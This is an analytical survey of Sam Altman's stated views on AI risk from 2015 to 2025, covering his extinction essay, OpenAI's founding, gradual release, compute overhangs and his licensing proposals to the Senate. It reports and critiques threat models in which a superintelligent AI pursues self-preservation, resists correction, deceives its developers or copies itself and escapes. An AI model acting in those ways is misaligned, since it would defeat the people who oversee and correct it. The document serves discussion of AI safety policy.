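# Sam Altman's stated views on AI risk and AGI, 2015 to 2025

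## The 2015 argument that machine intelligence could end humanity

Sam Altman is an American entrepreneur who has run OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, since 2019. Born in 1985, he dropped out of Stanford University after two years and co-founded Loopt, a location-based social network for smartphones. He later joined Y Combinator, a firm that invests small sums in very young companies, and its co-founder Paul Graham (2014) named him its next president in *Sam Altman for President*. Altman held that post in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he published a two-part essay on his personal blog about machines more capable than people. The first part explained why people should fear the technology, and the second asked governments to regulate it. The explanation in the first part is the baseline for reading his later statements.

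Altman's subject was "superhuman machine intelligence", or SMI. He avoided the word "artificial" because to him it implied something not real or not very good. Most writers instead use two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is a system that can do intellectual work across the board, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Definitions differ on how capable it must be. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk* (2023) required it to match humans on most cognitive tasks, while OpenAI that year required it to be generally smarter than humans. Altman has used the term in several senses. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest.

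An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what people intend. Takeoff is the transition from the first AGI to far more capable systems, which might take decades or, in a "hard" takeoff, weeks.

### The argument and its premises

In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate was more certain to arrive, but that it would probably leave some survivors, while a hostile or careless superhuman machine might leave none. He also thought people already feared the other large threats enough.

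Altman quickly became more confident that SMI would be built. *AI* (2014) said that AI in the usual scientific sense "likely won't work", but that AGI might, and would then be the biggest development in the history of technology. A year later, he found it extremely hard to believe that SMI was not very likely at some point. His main reason was that human intelligence may emerge from a small number of algorithms running on a great deal of computing power. He cited neuroscientists who suspected that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, runs one general algorithm, and recalled that his undergraduate adviser had regained interest in AI for the same reason. He added that human brains look much like chimpanzee brains yet produce wildly different abilities, and suggested that our own intelligence may also be a bunch of cheap tricks.

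This establishes little more than a possibility. Altman conceded that, since nobody understands how human intelligence works, "we could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away." Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's research director, told Elon Musk in February 2016 that the field still lacked several key ideas, and he listed unsupervised learning, transfer learning and lifetime learning among the open problems (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). The emergence guess has held up well on creativity, however. Altman admitted in 2015 that forty years of research had brought little progress on creativity, which many clever people took as a sign that SMI was remote. He had once expected creative work to remain exclusively human, according to Fortune (2023), and in October 2023 he told a conference that "creativity has been easier for AI than people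 thought."

Altman thought an SMI would more probably be indifferent to humans than hostile, and would wipe us out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. For example, a machine whose only aim is to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, which take up electricity and land. Altman himself compared this to handwashing, which people do to keep bacteria from getting in the way of their plans, without any ill will towards them. Survival is also a useful subgoal for nearly any goal, since a machine that has been switched off achieves none of its goals, and some forms of self-preservation "could clearly benefit from no humans."

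Much of this follows Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Altman called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) the best thing he had seen on the topic. In it, Bostrom defended two theses that together explain how a machine could be indifferent to humans and still kill them. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily adopt human values. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Altman summarized these ideas in one paragraph, without Bostrom's defence of them.

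Altman added an argument about evolution, which is weaker than what he borrowed. Programmers often give a learning program a "fitness function", a score that it tries to maximise. Altman expected that someone would eventually make this function "survive and reproduce", and he wrote that evolution would continue and humans might go away once they were no longer the fittest species. But natural selection acts on populations that copy themselves with variation, not on a single program that maximises a score. If such a program protects itself, it does so because survival serves its goal, as Bostrom argued. The evolutionary argument would apply to a world of many self-copying machines, but Altman did not develop that case.

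Altman made a stronger point when he recalled learning in the Stanford AI laboratory that "programs often achieve their fitness function in unpredicted ways." This is a small-scale version of the alignment problem, in which a programmer writes a score as a stand-in for what he wants and the program finds a way to raise the score without doing what he wanted. Altman gave no example, and an anecdote about student programs cannot show how a superhuman system would behave. It does show that people can choose a machine's goal without knowing what the machine will do.

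These points support a risk of extinction only if machines would have the power, as well as a motive, to take what humans need. Altman thought that machines were probably still far from building "killer robots with no help at all from humans", so the argument depends heavily on how fast they improve. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", so that things got out of control very quickly.

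In support, he called the progress of machine intelligence a "double exponential function". A quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially, increasing about a thousandfold in ten years. In a double exponential, the exponent itself grows exponentially, as when 2 is raised to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, giving 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion. Altman reasoned that programs and computing power were improving exponentially and that self-improving software would also improve itself exponentially. But multiplying one exponential by another gives a single, faster exponential, not a double one, since e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t). For his conclusion to hold, the *rate* of growth would have to rise exponentially, which might happen if each improved program were correspondingly better at making the next one. Altman asserted that this would happen, but it is the point in dispute.

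Bostrom was more careful on this point. He expressed the speed of a takeoff as the effort and skill that go into improving the system, divided by the system's "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve further. If the easy gains come first, recalcitrance rises, and self-improving software can slow down even as it gets smarter. Altman's phrase leaves out recalcitrance, though he acknowledged in the same sentence that progress might also be so gradual that "we may barely perceive it happening."

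The essay also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems to have room for many civilisations and yet we see no sign of any. One of Altman's "top 4 favorite explanations" was that biological intelligence always ends up creating machine intelligence, which destroys its makers and then "for some reason" makes itself undetectable. The last step undermines this explanation as evidence of the danger, because a machine that consumes resources on a grand scale ought to be easier to see than the civilisation it replaced, and Altman did not explain why it would be undetectable.

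### How soon, and what the sceptics answered

Altman found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether machine intelligence was ten years away or a hundred, and he wrote that it felt many years off to most people in the field. He said many people agreed that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) would be very dangerous but believed it would never arrive or was definitely far off, which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking." He also complained that people kept redefining intelligence each time a program mastered something, such as chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

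Altman made the same point through ridicule in *Technology predictions* (2015), a list of failed forecasts. It includes an admiral's assurance that the atomic bomb would never go off and a physicist's dismissal of atomic power, and it ends with the view that SMI is "prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people, 2015". The argument is weak, because one could compile a longer list of dismissals that turned out to be right. Oddly, he also included a forecast that was too optimistic, that Bitcoin would definitely trade at $10,000 by the end of 2014, which shows that experts can also be wrong by expecting too much.

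The best-known sceptic at the time was Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, worked on it at Google and then become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview reposted on 27 February in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* (Siegel, 2015), Ng compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now", and cited machine translation as evidence. Translation systems had been trained on nearly every parallel English and Chinese text, far more than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that the human learning algorithm must be very different. He said that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years off, that he did not know how to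 work on it productively, and that he worried more about jobs. Fortune (2016) reported that Ng was still using the Mars comparison a year later, when he told a conference that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

Many prominent researchers considered Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), and Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

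Ng's objections address only part of Altman's case. His translation example counts against the hope that the algorithms of 2015 would reach human level simply by training on more text, but not against the existence of better algorithms. He agreed with Altman that there was too much mysticism about creativity, and he did not say why a superhuman machine would be safe once built. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), one commenter noticed that Ng had rejected the Hollywood version of the danger and its nearness, but had left open whether intelligence and good goals go together. Another replied that people who are uncertain about dates cannot be confident of having enough time, which was also Altman's position. The real disagreement between Altman and Ng was over whether anyone could do useful safety work before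 knowing what the dangerous systems would look like. Ng had a serious point there in 2015, though his time scale of centuries has fared much worse.

### From the warning to OpenAI

In an on-stage interview at Airbnb's Open Air conference in June 2015, Altman said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Weinberger, 2015, *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*). TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* quotes him slightly differently, with "sort of" before "lead" and the companies "created with serious machine learning". Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, took the remark as at least partly a joke, and it should not be read as a probability estimate. But in the same interview Altman said that if he were President Obama,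 he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, pointed out that this was ten thousand times the size of the grant programme run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funded such research.

Altman explained why he wanted to start an AI laboratory despite these fears in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which became public years later. He had considered whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, with a non-profit to hold the technology for the world. In June he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", the distributed future that seemed to him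 the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he later recalled many dinners about AI that summer, a good number of them with Musk.

The reasoning has a gap. Even if nobody can stop AI, another laboratory helps only if it is more careful than its rivals and does not make them hurry. Altman partly addressed the first condition in November, when he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. In these messages he did not discuss whether a new competitor would speed up the race.

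OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a non-profit research company, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Its founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and just as hard to imagine how much it could harm society "if built or used incorrectly". They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Copies of that phrase differ in an important way. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day with the ending "as is possible safely", which makes distribution conditional on safety.

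The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs whether they would be empowering Dr. Evil if he used their work. Altman replied that most people are good and together they contain the bad ones, and he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought this future much more likely than one in which a single AI was a billion times more powerful than everything else. He considered the bad outcome to be a single AI of that kind with nothing to counteract it. He also told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

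Within a week, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted this exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and objected that Altman and Musk kept talking about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence "as if it were a microwave or something." A balance among many AIs protects people only if each AI does what its owner wants, and Alexander doubted that anyone would have such control. Software rarely does what its makers intend on the first attempt. People can patch a mapping program that sends drivers off a cliff, but a system cleverer than its makers might resist the patch. Alexander wrote that if Dr. Evil could direct the first superintelligence, that would be better news than we have any right to expect.

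He also questioned whether there would be many comparable AIs at all. He granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI rose slowly from below human level to above it. In a hard takeoff, where that rise is fast, there would be too little time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody "has" the AIs any more. Publishing the research would reduce the danger that one owner would dominate, but it would make this problem worse. The most careless group in the world could take what careful groups had discovered and run it without their testing, so the least cautious developer would set the pace.

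The objection is awkward for Altman because it is so close to his own essay. In early 2015 he had described machines that achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted, that do not care about people, and whose progress might suddenly accelerate sharply. His answer to Levy assumes that progress is gradual, which the essay also allowed for, and that the AIs' owners have solved alignment or come close. Even then the balance is not guaranteed, since attack may take less effort than defence. If someone released the engineered virus his essay described, a thousand well-behaved AIs might not contain it in time.

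The essay drew a reply inside OpenAI within weeks. A correspondent sent it to Musk on 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded it to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered the same morning. He agreed that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous. He proposed becoming "less open" as the technology got closer. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should share in the fruits of AI, and it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was useful in the short term for recruiting. Musk replied "Yup." Altman was on the thread, but the archive has no answer from him. In June 2015 he had written of an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, so his promise to Levy was already broader than his private plan. Sutskever's proposal addressed the worry about careless copiers but not Alexander's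 question about control. By 2023 Altman was basing his public case on releasing AI systems gradually.

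## Why he kept building: the 2023 case for gradual release

Altman set out the case for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published on 24 February 2023, three months after it opened ChatGPT to the public. The chatbot had a million users within days, and Microsoft followed with a reported $10 billion investment (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*). Altman now had to explain to a very large audience why he was building a technology he had called a threat to humanity's existence.

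Altman began by saying that AGI could increase abundance, speed up the world economy and help everyone with almost any mental task, though it would also bring a serious risk of misuse, "drastic accidents" and social disruption. Because the upside was so great, he did not believe it "possible or desirable" for society to stop developing AGI forever, so society and the developers had to work out how to develop it well. This reasoning applies only to a permanent stop. A reader who accepts everything he wrote about the benefits could still favour waiting twenty years, so Altman also needed a reason to build now.

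Altman wrote that he favored gradual release partly because what seems right in theory "often plays out more strangely than expected", and because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. In a footnote he gave OpenAI's mistakes as examples. Its founders had not expected scaling, the training of ever larger models with ever more computing power, to matter as much as it did. They had also wrongly thought they should release everything. OpenAI now meant to share access to its systems, and their benefits, safely, which withdrew the promise he had made to Levy in 2015. Another footnote listed "gifts", ways events had turned out better than expected. AGI seemed to need so much computing power that the world would know who was building it. Language models also learn from what people have written. Researchers had once imagined instead that agents would compete with each other and evolve intelligence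 out of human sight, much like the evolutionary danger in Altman's 2015 essay.

If nobody can plan for such a technology by theory alone, developers have to learn from real systems, and mistakes do less harm when those systems are weak. Altman therefore proposed releasing successively stronger systems to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which developers could not recover from a serious mistake. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. It lets developers find faults that they would have missed in the laboratory. In March 2023 Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the world's collective creativity would outdo that of all the testers OpenAI could hire, according to the excerpts in *What can we learn from Lex Fridman’s interview with Sam Altman?*, a commentary on LessWrong. Gradual release also gives the public and governments time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy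 and pass laws while the stakes are fairly low. As an early success in alignment, Altman cited the move from the first GPT-3, which simply continued whatever text it received, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

Altman also wrote in the post that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, and that OpenAI would be delighted if they were right, but "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential." He promised that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing systems shifted, for instance because releases were "accelerating an unsafe race". He thought it important that developers submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. At some point, he wrote, it might also be important to get independent review before starting to train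 a system, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. He wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and he wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. He gave no dates or thresholds for any of this, apart from a promise to say more about audits later that year.

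### Short timelines and slow takeoff

The most disputed paragraph of the post is about speed. Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI arrives soon or far in the future (the timeline) and whether the takeoff that follows is slow or fast. "Many of us" at OpenAI thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations.

Altman wanted a short timeline to AGI and a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff would leave time to find out by experiment how to make the systems safe. But if the takeoff were equally slow either way, a long timeline ought to be safer, because researchers would have more time beforehand and just as much during it. His preference for a short timeline therefore makes sense only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. He told Fridman in March that with long timelines "it's hard to have a slow take-off."

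The link is what researchers call a compute overhang, a stock of computing power ("compute") that could make progress sudden once somebody finds the right method. Suppose training the first AGI takes an amount of compute *C*, and the world's chips can supply an amount *A*. If researchers find the method when *A* is about equal to *C*, they must build more computers before they can train anything much larger, and that takes years. If they find it a decade later, when *A* has grown to 100 times *C*, they could train a system with 100 times the compute almost at once, or run a vast number of copies of the first one. The higher the ratio *A/C* when the method is found, the faster the takeoff can be. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that if the first AGI already strains the world's supply of chips, that supply limits the speed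 of whatever follows.

Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's founding plan in 2015, added a step that Altman had left out. In Alexander (2023), *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he guessed at the longer arguments behind Altman's post. If people hold back from research now, he suggested, they leave easy improvements in algorithms undiscovered. The first AI somewhat cleverer than people might then find those improvements itself and become far cleverer on the same machines before anyone noticed. If people have already found them, the AI would need more hardware to make that leap, and someone would probably notice if a rogue program ordered a billion dollars' worth.

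However, the overhang argument does not account for unspent money. In 2023 no developer had spent as much on compute as the richest companies and governments could afford. The owner of an AGI built soon would have plenty of money left to buy a bigger machine, and a short timeline makes this kind of overhang larger. Turning money into working computers takes longer than switching on idle chips, so Altman may be right on balance, but he offered no estimate.

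His other reason was that short timelines "seem more amenable to coordination". He did not explain why, but presumably he meant that only a few companies were near the frontier and more would arrive later. Lovely thought the claim was far from obvious. It is least convincing when a company shortens the timeline by releasing a product that starts a race with its rivals, because racing makes coordination harder.

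### The oil company and the draft

Alexander asked his readers to imagine ExxonMobil announcing that preventing climate change was its core value, and that it would do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might be touched, and then wonder why the company thought the threat was still to come and why it meant to keep pumping oil until then. Alexander felt the same about Altman's post. He acknowledged, though, that every half-degree of warming does harm, whereas AI may do little harm until it passes some level of ability, so an AI company could have a good reason to move fast before that point and carefully after it.

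He answered that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline". Forecasts for superintelligence on the site Metaculus had moved from around 2043 to 2031, a shift he thought somewhat exaggerated. Taken at face value, it cut the time left for alignment research from twenty years to eight. A defender of OpenAI can reply that later years are worth more because researchers will then have systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Studying industrial robot arms in the 1970s, for example, would have taught researchers little about controlling AGI. But if going faster removes twelve years before AGI and adds one year during the takeoff, that one year must be worth more than the twelve to justify the speed.

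Alexander doubted that it was. Alignment researchers told him that existing models already gave them plenty to work on, and one said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. He also doubted that OpenAI could build a lead now and use it to work on safety later. Google, Facebook and Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI staff) had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's.

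Alexander also did not think that OpenAI was releasing its systems gradually. He argued that a developer who wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Altman had partly answered this objection in January, when he said that the alternative to releasing weak systems early was to put out "what the whole industry will have in a few years" and give society no time to adjust. He also promised to release technology "much more slowly than people would like", and he told the Senate in May that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before its release. In his January answer, Altman assumed that the industry would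 have reached the same point on the same date without OpenAI, which Alexander denied.

ChatGPT also complicates Altman's case for gradual release. He said that developers had been able to use the underlying model for about ten months, and that the step up from GPT-3 should have been predictable. ChatGPT astonished the public anyway, and he admitted that he did not know why. So a small technical advance can still shock society. In *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, Fridman remarked that progress still looked to him like a series of leaps. Altman replied that OpenAI's goal was the opposite of "shock updates", conceded that "we're somehow missing the mark", and wondered whether to release systems in even smaller steps. He still defended gradual release in a later interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), saying that society and technology have to co-evolve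 and that "You can't just drop the thing at the end."

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment, doubted that gradual release would work even if OpenAI practised it faithfully. Altman had sent him a draft of the post, and Soares later published his comments alongside the final wording. He expected sharp jumps in ability whatever schedule a company chose, and he did not think that deploying weak systems would help with problems that allow only one attempt. The policy looked to him like a rationalization for the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. A system too weak to overpower people cannot show what it would do if it were strong enough, so developers might fix many harmless faults and still first encounter a fatal one in a system they can no longer correct. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman’s interview with Sam Altman?*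 similarly argues that reducing the number of one-shot situations is not enough unless the number falls to zero.

Fridman raised the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, that AI will probably kill everyone. Altman granted that there was "some chance of that", and said that the only way he knew to solve such a problem was "iterating our way through it, learning early". He also said that nobody had yet found a way to align a very powerful system. OpenAI's existing method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, worked only at the current scale. Whether iteration can produce a method that works for more powerful systems depends on how smoothly abilities grow. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, developers may catch one trying to deceive them while it is still bad at it, but they may get no such warning if abilities jump.

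The published post differs from the draft in several places on which Soares had commented.

| Soares's comment on the draft | What Altman did |
|---|---|
| The description of AGI's benefits was an understatement | Added that new knowledge would change "the limits of possibility" |
| Giving everyone early access would be like putting "a nuclear bomb in every household" | Kept the sentence |
| The condition for changing course was too vague | Added that the plans OpenAI would change were those "around continuous deployment" |
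| Capabilities were running far ahead of alignment | Added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase |
| One idea would fail unless early systems were already very well aligned | Deleted the sentence |

Other people also reviewed the draft, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and two members of OpenAI's board, so Soares may not have prompted every change. Soares thought Altman had reworded the text to allow for more points of view without changing his own. The added condition even narrows the promise. In the draft, OpenAI would have changed its "plans", but under the published wording it could stop releasing systems and keep building them.

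The sentence about the ratio is the most substantial addition, but Altman did not say how to measure it. In March he told Fridman that OpenAI's "degree of alignment" was rising faster than its capabilities, but again gave no measure. The best outside evidence concerns resources and is unfavourable. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and Fortune (2024) reported that five people familiar with the team's work supported his account.

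### Seven trillion dollars of chips

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make AI chips. Lovely pointed out that this contradicted Altman's post from a year earlier. If it is safer to build AGI soon because compute is still scarce, then making compute abundant removes the reason to hurry. He predicted that Altman would not raise the full sum, but even one per cent of it would nearly double annual worldwide spending on chip-making equipment. Lovely wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be good to hear it from him.

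Altman's public replies did not address the point. Daniel (2024) reported in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* that Altman told critics on X they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why "we" would fail. The critics Daniel quoted had other complaints. Sasha Luccioni of the AI platform Hugging Face warned about the water and minerals the plan would use, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, asked "What's the rush?" A month later Altman told Fridman that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion, but he called compute "the currency of the future" and wanted heavy investment in making more of it. A few minutes later he repeated that a short timeline and a slow takeoff were the safest combination, but he did not connect this to investment in compute.

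Chips that are already in use can still act as an overhang in a takeoff. On the day somebody finds the method for AGI, their owners could switch them to training a larger system or running copies of the first one. This weakens a possible defence of Altman, which is that an overhang consists of spare compute and busy chips are not spare. He expected people to use as much compute as the world could make if it was cheap enough, and he would have it read his email all day, for example. A short timeline with a fast takeoff was not the combination he had argued for, but in 2026 he said that he now expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", and that this was "stressful and anxiety-inducing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*.

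### What he said about the danger in 2023

Altman gave his best-known warning of that year before the post, at a venture capital event in San Francisco on 12 January 2023, when an audience member asked him for the best and worst cases for AI. Bove quotes him as saying that the worst case "is lights-out for all of us". The machine transcript *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* has "the bad case" instead, and includes the rest of the answer. He said the good case was so good that anyone describing it would "sound like a really crazy person", and imagined discovering more in one year than humanity had in 70,000. Directly after "lights out", he said that in the short term he worried more about "an accidental misuse case", and that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He thought that traditional AI safety thinkers revealed more about themselves than they meant to when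 they described AGI. He then said it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety and alignment work.

He meant the warning seriously, but he described an outcome without saying how likely it was. His dig at the safety thinkers was unfair, since the argument he had borrowed from Bostrom in 2015 assumes only that the machine is indifferent to people.

By March he had shifted his emphasis further towards near-term risks. He told Fridman that his current worries were disinformation and economic shocks far beyond anything people had prepared for, neither of which required superintelligence.

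On 16 May, Altman testified under oath to a United States Senate subcommittee (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and said, "You may have had in mind the effect on, on jobs," which he called his own biggest nightmare. He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs. Altman did not tell him that the 2015 sentence was about extinction. He answered that he expected a significant impact on jobs that was hard to predict, called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature", and said he was optimistic about the jobs of the future.

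Marcus, who was testifying beside Altman, gave his own view on jobs and then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. He said Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to reply. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

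Blumenthal's question did invite an answer about jobs, and Altman came closer to the older danger later in the hearing, when he proposed licensing powerful models and testing whether they could copy themselves and escape. Still, he had two chances to explain his own sentence and took neither. Alexander's essay relays a cynical explanation of such warnings from the writer Brian Chau, who suggests that OpenAI talks about danger because a company with dangerous products sounds exciting and innovative. But if Altman were using extinction as advertising, he would very likely have taken the chance to discuss it at a Senate hearing. The exchange is more consistent with Altman adjusting his description of the danger to his audience.

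Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Signatories agreed that the risk was real enough to deserve that priority. They did not have to give a probability or a date, support a pause or any particular law, or change their own work, so Altman could sign without altering OpenAI's plans. He made his own proposals to governments separately that month, at the hearing and in *Governance of superintelligence*.

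Critics objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Marcus had described some of these to the senators, including a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. That is true in principle, but legislators have limited time, and a company may be more comfortable discussing a distant danger than a present fault in its product. The objection fits Altman poorly, though. He had talked about jobs when a senator gave him an opening to discuss extinction, and in the months before he signed, he had talked at least as much about disinformation, elections and jobs as about extinction.

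## Licensing and regulation: what he asked of governments

Altman asked governments to regulate AI before he had an AI company. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), the second half of an essay calling superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) a threat to human survival, he wrote that the US government "and all other governments" should regulate its development. He thought governments often over-regulated technology, but made an exception when humanity's survival was in question. Ideally, the rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because he expected a great deal to depend on the first SMI.

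### The agency he wanted in 2015

He wanted a new agency for the job because he thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust. The agency would watch for groups anywhere that were training a powerful machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies would periodically show it what their systems could do, without having to reveal how. "Beyond a certain checkpoint", which he did not define, it could require developers to work only on computers cut off from all networks, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside review. Governments would also fund groups that complied, especially safety researchers, and work out a long-term plan for living alongside SMI.

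His remaining proposal was that the first SMI should operate under rules requiring it not to harm humanity, to detect other SMIs under development without acting against them, and otherwise to have no effect on the world. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build this. Even if somebody did, companies would have little reason to make it, because a machine with no effect on the world could not cure a disease or earn money.

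He was not very optimistic about the safeguards either, and expected them to work only against accidental errors. He relied on developers' need for funding to help enforce the rules, because most venture capital firms and large companies do not want to break major laws. He thought a well-funded group was more likely to build SMI than a "lone wolf in a garage". He wanted "minimal drag on innovation", but he dismissed the worry that regulation would let another country build SMI first. He wrote that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome US companies' head start and talent. Ten years later, the worry about losing to another country was his main argument against strict rules.

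### The licensing plan of May 2023

At the Senate hearing where Altman described his worst fear, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Hendrix's transcript, and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape, before release. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

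Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI licensing to nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a plant. He asked whether the threat of being put out of business would give companies an incentive to behave, and Altman agreed that an agency should have that power. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside Altman, did not want a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

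Senator Jon Ossoff pointed out that any such law would have to define what it covered. Altman said the easiest threshold was the amount of compute used to train a model, though it would have to move as researchers found more efficient algorithms. For example, if a law required a licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenfold gain in efficiency would let a developer build an equally capable model with 10^24 calculations and no licence. Altman therefore preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, which he called harder but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named a model that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help create "novel biological agents".

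A capability threshold is hard to apply to development, which Altman wanted licensed as well as release. A regulator would have to estimate a model's abilities before it existed, probably from its compute. His first example, persuasive models, was also too broad, because it might have covered GPT-4. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was not for "what these models are capable of today" but for the more powerful systems on the way to AGI. Yet he had already told Senator Josh Hawley that the ability of models to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns for the next year's election.

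Altman wanted to spare small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects the intense licensing he had in mind for leading developers, though he said they might still need some rules. He also rejected an open letter's call that spring for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He objected to a pause of fixed length and preferred safety standards that a model must meet before training.

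Altman asked for less in his written statement than in his answers to the senators. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a crucial threshold of capabilities. Registration requires a developer to tell the government what it is doing, while licensing also lets the government refuse permission. A registration law would have satisfied the written proposal without giving anyone the power Altman endorsed in his exchange with Graham.

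### An international inspectorate, and the case against stopping

Six days after the hearing, Altman published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They expected the world eventually to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Altman had similarly told the senators that the chip supply chain gave the United States a way to set standards that other countries would have to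 work with.

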